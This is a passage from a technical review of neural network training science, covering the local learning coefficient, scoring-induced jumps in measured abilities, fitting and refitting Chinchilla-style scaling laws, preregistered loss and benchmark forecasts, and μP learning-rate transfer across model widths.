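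Kangaslahti and colleagues repeated the analysis on a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Some groups matched recognisable grammatical patterns, such as the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Again, some split curves changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly.

Kangaslahti and colleagues define a breakthrough as the moment when a curve's slope changes most. Even a gentle curve has such a moment, so the count of breakthroughs shows when each group changed fastest but not how sudden the change was. Contributions from different directions can also cancel, and a sharp improvement along one direction is less interesting if a setback along another leaves the model's answer the same.

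In other settings, splitting the loss by example can be enough to reveal sudden changes. Barez and colleagues report that Chang and others tracked the loss on a million held-out tokens in five training runs. The loss on some individual tokens rose or fell suddenly, at similar points in different runs.

### The local learning coefficient

Another way to look for changes in the shape of the loss is to measure the local learning coefficient, λ. Unlike sharpness, which depends on how the weights are scaled, λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function.

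Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it for a point w* where the loss has a local minimum. Suppose that someone weighs all the settings near w* by how well they explain n training examples, as in Bayesian inference. The negative logarithm of their total weight is the free energy, and for large n it is approximately

F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n

A region with lower free energy gets more of the total probability. The first term is smaller when the fit is better, and the second is larger when the solution is more complex. For example, suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 50. With 10,000 examples, their free energies are about 1,192 and 1,461, so the simple solution is more probable. With 100,000 examples, they are about 11,115 and 10,576, so the complicated one is more probable. A learner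 could therefore switch abruptly from one solution to the other as the data grows. But n is the number of examples, not training steps, and the formula does not describe gradient descent, so experiments are needed to find out whether λ is informative about ordinary training.

λ also has a geometric definition. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum usually shrinks in proportion to ε^λ (sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor). For the loss w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so halving ε halves the volume. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is ¼, so halving ε reduces the volume by only 16%. The second minimum is simpler in the sense that many more settings near it do almost equally well.

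No one can calculate this volume for a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. Starting at w*, the sampler repeatedly takes a noisy gradient step, with an extra pull back towards w*. The aim is to visit each setting w with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (c/2)|w − w*|²)

where β = 1/log n and c is the strength of the pull. The estimate is

nβ × (average loss of the samples − L(w*))

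With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so an average increase of 0.001 in the loss gives an estimate of about 72.

Lau and colleagues found that an image classifier trained with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum ended with a lower estimate of λ and better test accuracy, even though most of the training losses had fallen to zero. Barez and colleagues report that Hoogland and others studied small transformers and found that the trend in the estimate changed at times that matched known stages of development, such as the formation of particular attention structures. Wang and others estimated λ for one attention head at a time in a two-layer model. Heads with similar functions had similar λ curves, and the team used the curves to find a previously unknown circuit for common word sequences. This is evidence that the estimate can help researchers discover structure,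 as well as match events they already know about.

The estimate depends heavily on how the sampler is set up. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), repeated estimates for a single trained model varied systematically with the strength of the pull. The paper recommends keeping the settings fixed when comparing networks. Yet the five experiments in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) needed step sizes that differed by a factor of up to 300 to keep the sampler stable. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes calibrating the settings on deep linear networks, whose true λ is known, but settings that work there may not suit a transformer. *From Global to Local* (2025) warns that the standard sampler can return plausible but wrong values. A variant that adapts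 its step size to each weight works over a wider range of settings, and its errors are obvious when it fails.

The most detailed test at larger scale is *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026), which examined all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model with a billion weights on the task of closing nested brackets. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. Pulling the weights back strongly enough to prevent this overwhelmed the loss, so the samples carried no information about the model.

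Ji and colleagues therefore restricted their samples to the region where the model's predictions stayed nearly the same. There, ordinary curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate, and the higher-order part was typically about 0.03% of it. This is a problem for the theory, because its main advantage is supposed to be that it captures structure that curvature misses. The estimate also kept growing as the team gave the loss more influence over the samples, so they had no single value to report as λ.

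The study compared these measurements with the effect of removing each attention head or neuron layer. Over training, changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in its effect, typically at 0.51. But the correlation was almost as high, 0.50, when the median effect across the model replaced each component's own effect, so most of the agreement came from a trend that the components shared. The standard sampler did track one specific development that none of the local measures followed, the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last unclosed bracket. Its output may be a useful observable even though, at this scale, it doesn't measure the local learning coefficient. The study covers only one model and one artificial task.

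### Jumps that come from the score

All of these methods assume that a hidden change exists. In 2023, Schaeffer and others argued that many apparent jumps in the abilities of language models come from how researchers score answers. Their argument, which Barez and colleagues summarise, was about models of different sizes, but the arithmetic is the same for checkpoints of one model.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of success is p¹⁰. When p rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the chance of success rises from about 0.11 to 0.60. The effect is stronger for longer answers. With 50 tokens, the chance of success is practically zero at p = 0.80, only 0.08 at 0.95, and 0.61 at 0.99. Forecasts of benchmark scores have to account for this pattern, in which the model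 improves steadily but the score stays near zero for most of that time and then rises sharply.

A threshold can have a similar effect on a single answer. In the student-teacher experiment on grokking, the outputs were continuous numbers, and Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its error was below 0.01. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) derives when grokking occurs in a linear model, defining that time as when accuracy reaches 95%. A linear model has no circuit to assemble, so delayed generalisation does not by itself prove that a network has learned an algorithm.

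Barez and colleagues accept that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all. Chen and others trained models to fill in missing words and saw the loss itself drop sharply as attention heads began to follow the grammatical structure of sentences. Accuracy on a grammar test improved only afterwards. The sudden changes in the loss on individual tokens can't come from an all-or-nothing score either. In the modular addition experiment, the answer is a single token, so there are no probabilities to multiply. The test loss still fell suddenly along with the jump in accuracy.

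A continuous measure can fall suddenly even when the mechanism behind it developed gradually. In modular addition, restricted loss had already been falling for thousands of epochs before the sudden drop. Barez and colleagues cite a similar result by Singh and others, who found that in controlled settings many induction heads developed gradually and their combined effect produced the sharp change.

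### Telling the two readings apart

The easiest way to check whether an all-or-nothing score created a jump is to rescore the same checkpoints using the probability the model gives to each correct token. If it did, these probabilities should rise smoothly and account for the all-or-nothing score at every checkpoint, and the jump should come later for longer answers. If the probabilities themselves jump, the scoring rule is not the explanation. Saving checkpoints close together helps, because a steady change can look like a jump when it is measured only once before and once after.

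Even if the result is smooth, averaging may have hidden several jumps, so the next step is to examine individual examples and, where the mechanism is known, its parts. If the parts change slowly while the token probabilities change quickly, that would suggest the pattern seen in grokking.

Interventions can show whether a proposed mechanism matters. Olsson and others changed the attention calculation so that an induction circuit could form within a single layer. With this change, one-layer models gained an ability to use context that they otherwise lack, and deeper models gained it earlier in training. This links the ability to the circuit, which changing the scoring rule could not do, but it doesn't establish that the circuit formed abruptly.

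Most of this evidence is retrospective. Researchers usually study a mechanism in a trained network, design a measure for it, and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. A stricter test would fix the measure and the warning threshold on one set of runs, then use them to predict when the jump occurs in new runs. It would need several seeds because networks near a jump can fall into distinct groups. The forecasts of grokking delay come closest to this test, but they apply to small networks on artificial tasks.

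## Forecasting the loss and abilities of larger models

A wrong forecast matters much more for a large language model than for a grokking delay, because the company training the model has to commit most of the money before it can see the result. Its engineers usually train a series of small models first, fit a curve to their losses, and extend the curve to the size they want. If they publish the predicted loss before the large run starts, nobody can adjust the theory afterwards to match the result. Forecasts of loss have done well in tests of this kind, but forecasts of benchmark scores, which matter more to users, have been less reliable.

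### A formula from 2022

The best-known scaling law dates from 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used it to plan a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term is the loss added by having a finite network, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

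For a network with 1 billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens, the three terms are 1.69, 0.35 and 0.54, so the predicted loss is about 2.58. With ten times as many weights and tokens, the first term stays at 1.69, the other two fall to 0.16 and 0.28, and the predicted loss is about 2.13.

The formula also helps engineers divide a budget. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOPs), so the second network needs a hundred times as much compute as the first. Within a fixed budget, a larger network has to see fewer tokens. The best split satisfies

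αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α + β)), where C is the compute, and the reducible loss, L − E, shrinks as C^(−αβ/(α + β)).

The 2022 constants are outdated. They were fitted to one company's models and text, and later researchers found that other values fit the same data better.

### How fitting choices move the exponents

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from the 2022 study and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085 and α = 0.35. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) repeated the exercise with nearly the same results and found β = 0.37, well above the original 0.28.

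Rounding caused part of the problem. Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise values of the original constants in comments in the paper's source file, where β was 0.2849 rather than 0.28. The third term divides by 20 billion raised to the power β, so this small change reduces the term from 0.54 to 0.48. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also mentions a fault in the optimiser used to fit the constants.

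The following table shows what each set of constants predicts.

| Constants | Loss, 1 billion weights, 20 billion tokens | Loss, 10 billion weights, 200 billion tokens | Loss, 1 trillion weights, 20 trillion tokens | Best split of 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as published | 2.58 | 2.13 | 1.80 | 5.6 billion weights, 360 billion tokens |
| 2022, unrounded | 2.53 | 2.11 | 1.79 | 6.9 billion weights, 290 billion tokens |
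| Refit by Barkeshli and colleagues | 2.53 | 2.13 | 1.88 | 10 billion weights, 200 billion tokens |

The 2022 constants and the refit predict nearly the same loss for the two smaller networks. For the largest, the 2022 constants predict a loss below 1.82, the refit's lower limit for any network. The two differ even more on how to split a compute budget between network size and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues had also used two other methods, which agreed with each other but not with this formula. The refitted formula agrees with both, at about 20 tokens per weight. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* tested the original analysis under various disturbances and found this advice robust, so it has held up better than the published constants.

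Leaving out the floor causes larger errors than rounding does. Under the refit, loss with unlimited data falls from 2.17 at 1 billion weights to 1.98 at 10 billion. A power law without a floor can fit both points, but its exponent is 0.04 instead of 0.35. At a trillion weights, it predicts a loss of 1.64, while the refit gives 1.85. Barkeshli and colleagues found a smaller effect in six Pythia models, where dropping the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two.

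Sometimes the data don't determine the floor. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits the same formula to networks that sort jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, into 210 classes. The classes overlap, so the true floor must be above zero, but the fitted value was close to zero, with an upper limit of about 0.2.

Researchers also have to decide which weights to count. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that the best network size grows as compute to the power 0.73, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues put the power at about 0.5. With a hundred times the compute, the best network is 29 times as large under the first rule and 10 times as large under the second. Kaplan's team had left out the embedding weights, a table that assigns a vector to each token. In a two-layer transformer of width 64 with a vocabulary of 50,000, this table holds about 3.2 million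 numbers and the layers hold 0.1 million. At width 2,048 each holds about 100 million. The same series of networks therefore spans a factor of 1,000 in size without the embedding weights and about 60 with them. Barkeshli and colleagues came close to both published powers using one set of two-layer transformers and changing only which weights they counted.

Even with these choices settled, uncertainty in the exponent makes a forecast less certain the further it extends past the fitted runs. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that the forecast's range widens in proportion to the logarithm of that distance. If the exponent is off by 0.02, the forecast of reducible loss is off by about 10% at a hundred times the largest fitted run and 20% at ten thousand times. Quite different constants can also fit the same runs about equally well. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) treats this as a case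 of the Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman applied to such ties between models.

A formula can fit existing runs closely and still predict larger ones poorly. *Skaling* (2026) compares the 2022 formula with an alternative in which the effects of model size and data do not simply add. On one large set of runs, the 2022 formula reached an R² of 0.995, but its error at the far end of the extrapolation was three times its error inside the fitted range. The alternative did only slightly better there. When both formulas were fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid of model sizes and data amounts, the alternative's error at the far end was about a sixth of the 2022 formula's.

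The 2022 formula has limits that refitting can't remove. For a fixed amount of data, it always predicts a lower loss for a larger network, so it can't describe overfitting. It also leaves out batch size. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) presents a model that includes batch size and predicts loss more accurately than the 2022 formula. Barkeshli and colleagues propose replacing the formula with a small neural network that predicts the loss from N and D, which nearly halved the error on held-out runs. But this network has no exponents to interpret. They also fitted a separate curve to the data for each network size and found that the data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, so the single β in the formula may be an average of exponents that vary with network size.

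*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey by Li and others, who found that published scaling-law estimates were hard to reproduce and that those based on small models were unreliable. This is a problem because scaling laws are meant to predict the performance of large models from experiments on small ones.

### Why loss curves of different sizes coincide

A scaling law of this kind predicts the end of a run. It also helps to explain why the rescaled loss curves described earlier coincide for networks of different sizes. Qiu and colleagues, in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million weights on chess games and on small generated images, and simpler networks on an artificial task. For each size they estimated t*, the number of training tokens that makes the best use of compute. They then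 subtracted the estimated floor L₀ and divided by the final value:

ℓ(x) = [L(xt*) − L₀] / [L(t*) − L₀]

where x is the fraction of the run completed.

To see why size drops out, suppose that the loss after t tokens of a network with p weights is

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

in units that absorb the constants. The best training length satisfies μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν), the same balance as in the budget calculation above. So at the end of every run, whatever the size, the data term is r = ν/μ times the size term. During the run the size term stays fixed, and the data term is x^(−μ) times its final value. This gives

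ℓ(x) = (r x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

which no longer contains p. With r = 1 and μ = 0.5, every network has 1.5 times its final reducible loss a quarter of the way through training. If the larger networks trained for too long, so that their data term ended at half the size term, their value at that point would be 1.33 and their curves would lie below the others. Subtracting the wrong floor also spoils the match, because it leaves a constant that does not shrink with the other two terms.

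This derivation applies to a constant learning rate, but in practice engineers lower the rate during training, which bends the loss curve into shapes that no sum of power laws fits. Qiu and colleagues modelled the bend by treating part of the loss as noise, proportional to the learning rate times the variance of the gradient. With one fitted constant, 0.21, they predicted the curves for several schedules, model sizes and training lengths on the image data. The ratio of this variance to the reducible loss depended almost entirely on x, so a given schedule bends the curves of models of all sizes by about the same factor.

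With a constant learning rate, the rescaled curves differed from each other about as much as runs with different seeds did. They differed less than that when the rate fell to zero, in some cases over the last half of training. This is possible because Qiu and colleagues divided each curve by its own final loss. A run whose loss is high by chance late in training usually also ends with a high loss, so the division cancels most of the chance variation, and a low learning rate adds little new noise after that point.

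The curves no longer matched when the training settings were poor. In the chess experiment, Qiu and colleagues made the number of tokens grow as p^1.2 instead of the estimated best p^1.02, and the larger networks' curves shifted downwards, as the formula predicts. In the artificial task, they kept the same learning rate at every width instead of adjusting it, and the curves separated even among small networks whose final losses were nearly identical. Comparing the curves can therefore reveal a fault that can't be seen in the final loss.

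These networks were small, with only an eightfold range of sizes, and the argument assumes the power laws hold. If the shared curve holds for a new size, an engineer could get the final reducible loss by dividing the reducible loss partway through a run by the curve's value at that point. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) reports that one can generally estimate a model's final loss about a third of the way through its training.

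### Exponents from the statistics of text

To explain an exponent as well as fit it, a theory would have to derive it from something measured separately. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) has come closest to this for ordinary text. Its theory covers the case where the amount of data, not network size or compute, limits the loss.

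It uses two measurements. The first is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens as the distance n between them grows. The strength of the link is the largest singular value of a table of how much more often each pair of tokens occurs at that distance than it would by chance, and it falls roughly as n^(−β). This β is a property of the text, not the data exponent in the 2022 formula. The second is how much extra context reduces the uncertainty about the next token. The gap between that uncertainty and its floor shrinks roughly as n^(−γ), where n is now the number of tokens of context.

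A sample of P tokens gives a noisy estimate of the links, with errors of order 1/√P. A network can detect the link at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than this, so its useful context extends to a distance that grows as P^(1/(2β)). Putting that distance into the second relation gives

L − L_∞ ∝ P^(−α_D), with α_D = γ/(2β)

where L_∞ is the loss with unlimited data and context.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These values give α_D = 0.185, so 100 times as much data should make the useful context about 14 times as long and reduce the excess loss to 43% of its original value. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94, so α_D = 0.141.

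They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers on different amounts of each text. On WikiText, the exponents they fitted to the learning curves agreed with the prediction within the error bars for all eight data points. On TinyStories, they agreed for fits to as many as ten of the first twelve. The theory also predicts the loss at each context length n. The loss curves for different n look very different, but they fell onto one curve when Cagnetta and colleagues divided P by n^(2β) and multiplied the loss by n^γ, which is less likely to happen by chance than a matching slope.

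The theory has no free parameters in the sense that nobody tuned γ or β to fit the slope, but it still involves some choices. Counting can't give the uncertainty at long contexts, because most long passages occur only once, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of their best-trained networks. The theory therefore connects how the loss varies with context to how it varies with data, and somebody has to train a good network before using it. Different architectures gave nearly the same γ, which supports treating it as a property of the text. The links in WikiText follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and the team used the first. The resulting β is uncertain by 0.16, so the range for the predicted slope is fairly wide, at 0.141 ± 0.025.

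The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context it can detect. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens and expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and fixed kernels. In their experiments the useful context reached only a few tens of tokens, far less than current models use. The formula gives only the slope of one curve, so an engineer forecasting loss would still have to fit the loss floor and the constant in front of the power law.

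### Power laws from data that has none

Scaling laws for the loss are often attributed to power laws in the data, such as Zipf's law for word frequencies. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether power laws in the data are necessary by training two-layer transformers on random walks. They connected 8,192 points at random with about 53,000 links and generated sequences by moving repeatedly from a point to one of its neighbours. Neither the frequencies of the points nor the probabilities of the moves follow a power law, and the correlations along a walk decay exponentially.

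The loss still fell as a power law, with an average exponent of 1.03 for network size and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves fitted worse, with a squared error about 7 times as large for size and 24 times as large for data. The comparison included no other alternatives, so another shape might fit just as well.

They then made the data more like language in stages. The simplest version was a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it, with probabilities counted from web text. The next was text generated by small transformers trained on web text.

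| Training data | Estimated entropy | Exponent for size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language bigrams | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Output of a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Output of a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 3.18 | 0.35 or about 0.5 | 0.51 |

The entropy is a rough estimate of how unpredictable the next token is. As the data became more structured, the size exponent fell by about half, while the data exponent hardly changed. The two values in the last row come from two ways of scaling the initial weights and learning rates with width. Barkeshli and colleagues call that comparison preliminary. If it holds, the statistics of the text alone can't determine the size exponent.

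The random walks show that the loss can follow a power law even when the data doesn't. This doesn't refute the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, which is about text. In a random walk, the next move depends only on the current point, so more data can't reveal useful links further back. The loss falls because the network gets better at using the current token, and the theory for text assumes this part of learning is fast enough to neglect. Several mechanisms may therefore produce power laws, in which case a power law alone would be poor evidence for any of them.

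The two studies also report very different data exponents for ordinary text, about 0.5 in one and 0.14 to 0.19 in the other. They used different texts and training conditions, but their treatment of the loss floor may also contribute to the difference. Barkeshli and colleagues fit a floor along with each exponent, whereas Cagnetta and colleagues rescale the whole loss without subtracting a floor. It would be a mistake to compare the exponents directly until someone analyses the same runs both ways.

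### Forecasts on the record

Most published tests of scaling laws are backtests. The researcher already has the large model's result, leaves it out of the fit, and checks how close the forecast would have come. An honest backtest is useful, but the researcher can still try several formulas and report only the one that forecast best.

In 2026, Will Held and colleagues trained a series of models called Delphi for Marin, a project that trains language models in the open. They used a fixed recipe to set the size, data and training settings for each compute budget. They fitted a law to the smaller models and registered a forecast of the largest model's loss. That model had 25 billion weights and trained on 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page released with one of the smaller models, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times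 less compute than the run.

A forecast error of 0.2% is a very good result, even though expressing the error as a percentage of the total loss makes any forecast look better, because the floor makes up most of the total. In the refitted 2022 formula, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 16%, from 2.53 to 2.13, which is much larger than the error. The same error would be about 1.4% of the reducible part of the loss.

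The project tried again in spring 2026 with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the weights (here, 16 billion of 129 billion). Liang (2026) announced in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team had registered a predicted loss of 2.252 about a month before the run finished, and that the final loss was lower. Although a lower loss means a better model, the difference still counts as a forecasting error.

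Two runs by one team are a small sample, and both depended on keeping the recipe fixed. Still, few of the observables proposed for a theory of training have been publicly tested in this way. Biderman and colleagues note that laboratories also compare the early part of a run with the forecast to catch problems before wasting more compute.

### From loss to benchmark scores

A developer can forecast a model's loss accurately and still not know what the model will be able to do. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites experiments by Liu and others in which models with nearly identical losses differed substantially on practical tasks. Forecasting task scores directly is difficult because small models often get almost every question wrong, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate. All-or-nothing scoring adds to the difficulty because it can make steady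 improvement look like a sudden jump.

One solution is to forecast in two steps. Marin first predicts a smoother quantity, such as the probability the model assigns to the correct choice in a multiple-choice test, then converts it into a score using an S-shaped curve fitted to other models. In the Delphi series, scores stayed near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs, while the probabilities were already improving smoothly. The second step relies on the relationship between probability and score being the same for the new model as for the older ones.

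*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy directly from compute, without first predicting loss. If the number of training tokens per weight stays fixed, the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of compute. For example, if it halves with every tenfold increase in compute and a model has 25% accuracy, models trained with 10 and 100 times as much compute would have 50% and 71% accuracy. The method works only if the smallest models already score above chance.

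van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around the zeros by making the questions easier. They show the model part of a worked solution, either its opening or the whole text with some words masked, and vary how much it sees. In a third method, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each token of the answer. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help. The Delphi models scored almost nothing on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, until about 10²² FLOPs. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scored above 7%.

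They found that extra help and extra compute had similar effects, so that one could trade a certain amount of help for a certain amount of compute. They therefore fitted a single formula to both:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L)σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the logarithm of compute or of model size, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. F, L and A set the lowest and highest possible scores, and all the symbols except C, H and σ are constants to fit. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the original test.

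The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A forecast based on smaller models' scores with hints from a stronger model came within 3 percentage points, using only models with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low, and including models with up to 10²² FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

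The improvement is large, but these were backtests, and the ordinary curve was a weak baseline because it ignored the probabilities that a two-step forecast would use. The main comparison also excluded any family whose models, without hints, all scored zero or all scored above zero, which concentrates the test on the cases where hints should help most. A developer would also want to know about the families that score zero throughout, since those might be about to gain an ability.

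### How far the benchmark forecasts reach

Other attempts have done less well. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), only a minority of the laws studied extrapolated reliably. The paper explains that forecasts work best when scores are roughly linear in some transformed version of the loss. Often the relationship is not linear, and some scores fall and then rise again as models grow.

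How far a forecast extrapolates also matters here. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) backtested forecasts of the chance that a model solves a problem within a given number of attempts. On the benchmark it examined, forecasts were useful when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target model's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. The thousandfold gap in the hint experiment is therefore impressive, but the result comes from one series of models on one test.

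Flexible predictors can do better than fixed formulas. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the histories of public models to predict a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. The network also worked on model families that were not in its training data. But it explains almost nothing about why accuracy changes, and it needs data from the early part of the run it is forecasting.

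A forecast is more useful with a range that reflects its uncertainty. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) constructs 95% intervals for the scores of models left out of the fit, and nearly all the intervals contain the true score. Their width varies greatly between benchmarks. Most of the width comes from real variation between models with similar characteristics, so fitting the same law to more models would not narrow the intervals much.

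Much of that variation comes from what developers do after the main training run. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated what the best models achieve at each level of training compute. They fitted a curve near the top of the scores from about 7,000 checkpoints released between 2022 and 2026, and checked whether the expected share of later models fell below it. On four of six benchmarks, the share was less than 2 percentage points from the expected value. In mathematical reasoning, the top scores for the same amount of compute kept rising, so a curve fitted to older models was soon too low.

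## Carrying training settings from small networks to large ones

A forecast based on well-tuned small networks will be too optimistic if the large network trains with a poor learning rate. Engineers can't search for the best learning rate at full size, because each attempt would take as much computation as the training run itself. They therefore tune a small network and carry its settings over to the large one. This works only if they know which settings to keep and which to change.

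### What a scale model has to hold fixed

Engineers who test scale models have the same problem. In a pipe, for example, whether a fluid flows smoothly or turbulently depends on the Reynolds number:

Re = density × speed × diameter / viscosity

Flow in a pipe is usually smooth at Reynolds numbers below about 2,000 and turbulent above about 4,000. Water moving at 5 cm per second through a pipe 10 cm wide has a Reynolds number of about 5,000. In a model pipe 1 cm wide, water at the same speed has a Reynolds number of only 500, so its flow would be smooth, unlike the flow in the original. If the water in the model moves ten times as fast, the Reynolds number is 5,000 again and the flow is turbulent, as in the original.

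Simon and colleagues compare the study of hyperparameters to the study of turbulent fluids. Calculating the path of a turbulent fluid is extremely difficult, but an engineer can use the Reynolds number to quickly predict how the fluid will behave in a wider pipe. Similarly, a theorist who can't solve the equations of training may still find combinations of settings, such as the learning rate times the width, that keep a network's behaviour steady as it grows.

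### How width changes a training step

A neuron in a layer of width n adds up n products, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. At the start of training the weights are random, usually with variance 1/n. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the sum has about the same size at any width.

The changes that a training step makes do not cancel like this. The gradient for each weight wⱼ is proportional to its input xⱼ, so a step on one example moves all the weights in directions that push the sum the same way. Adam moves each weight by roughly η, whatever the size of its gradient. If the inputs are around 1 in size, the neuron's sum changes by about

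η × n

With η = 0.001, the change is 0.26 at width 256 and 8.2 at width 8,192. The wider network needs a learning rate 32 times lower to keep the change the same.

If the learning rate were lowered in every layer as width grows, a very wide network would hardly learn its embeddings. Looking up a token's embedding involves no sum over the width, so each update changes the embedding layer's activations by about the learning rate η at any width.

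Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, worked out a separate rule for each layer under plain gradient descent. Their maximal update parameterisation, or μP, sets the initial weights and learning rates so that every layer changes as much as it can without blowing up as the width grows. Yang, Hu and others extended it to Adam in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), which also contains a very small example. Take a network with one input, one output and two lists of n weights, U and V:

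f(x) = (V · U)x

Under the standard set-up, the entries of U have variance 1 and those of V have variance 1/n. One step of gradient descent with η = 1 adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ depends on the error. The new product is

V · U + θ U · U + θ V · V + θ² U · V

U · U is a sum of n squares that average 1, so after one step the output grows in proportion to the width n. μP gives V a smaller starting variance, 1/n², and uses a learning rate of n for U and 1/n for V, so the two middle terms become (θ/n) U · U and θn V · V. Both are about θ at any width.

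Yang and Hu also proved that, within the family of scaling rules they considered, any infinite-width limit that neither blows up nor stays fixed during training is either rich or lazy. The standard rule is lazy once the learning rate is low enough to prevent a blow-up. When they checked the limits on the learning rate with small networks trained on CIFAR-10, the highest usable rate fell in proportion to 1/width under the standard rule and stayed constant under μP.

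### Checking the rule and using it

Practitioners check that they have applied μP correctly by training networks of several widths for a few steps and plotting how much the activations have changed. The change should be about the same at every width. Yang's team did this for four steps of Adam on transformers. Under the standard rule, the output scores and attention scores changed more in wider networks after one step, but the word embeddings did not change more with width. Under μP, each of the three changed by a similar amount at every width.

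A second check is that under μP, a wider network's training loss should never be higher than a narrower one's at the same point in training, so an early exception suggests a mistake in the code. This held for transformers with widths from 256 to 32,768, except for a brief early period that may have been noise, since the team trained only one seed. Rescaled loss curves that coincide across sizes, as described in the previous section, are another sign of good settings.

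The main experiments tested whether settings found on a small network were good enough for a large one. For a translation model with 40 million weights, the team compared tuning the model directly with tuning a version a quarter as wide and copying its settings to the full model. Both methods used the same total compute, and the team repeated the whole search 25 times. The median score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, was 35.00 for direct tuning and 35.33 for transfer. At the 25th percentile the gap was larger, at 33.62 for direct tuning and 35.27 for transfer, because the compute budget allowed only five attempts per search with direct tuning but 64 with transfer. When the team copied the small model's settings without μP, training diverged.

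They then tuned a model with 13 million weights and used its settings to train BERT-large, a language model with 350 million. The test loss was 1.683, compared with 1.731 for an established set of hyperparameters. The tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once.

The largest test used a 40-million-weight model to choose settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. The search took 7% of the compute of the main run, and the resulting model performed about as well as the original GPT-3 model twice its size. But the comparison was flawed, because the team's own rerun with the original settings mistakenly used a different form of attention, and the μP model used more precise arithmetic to avoid numerical faults. The translation experiment is smaller but gives cleaner evidence.

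Later work studied transfer in models of up to 10 billion weights, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026).

### Why the best learning rate settles early

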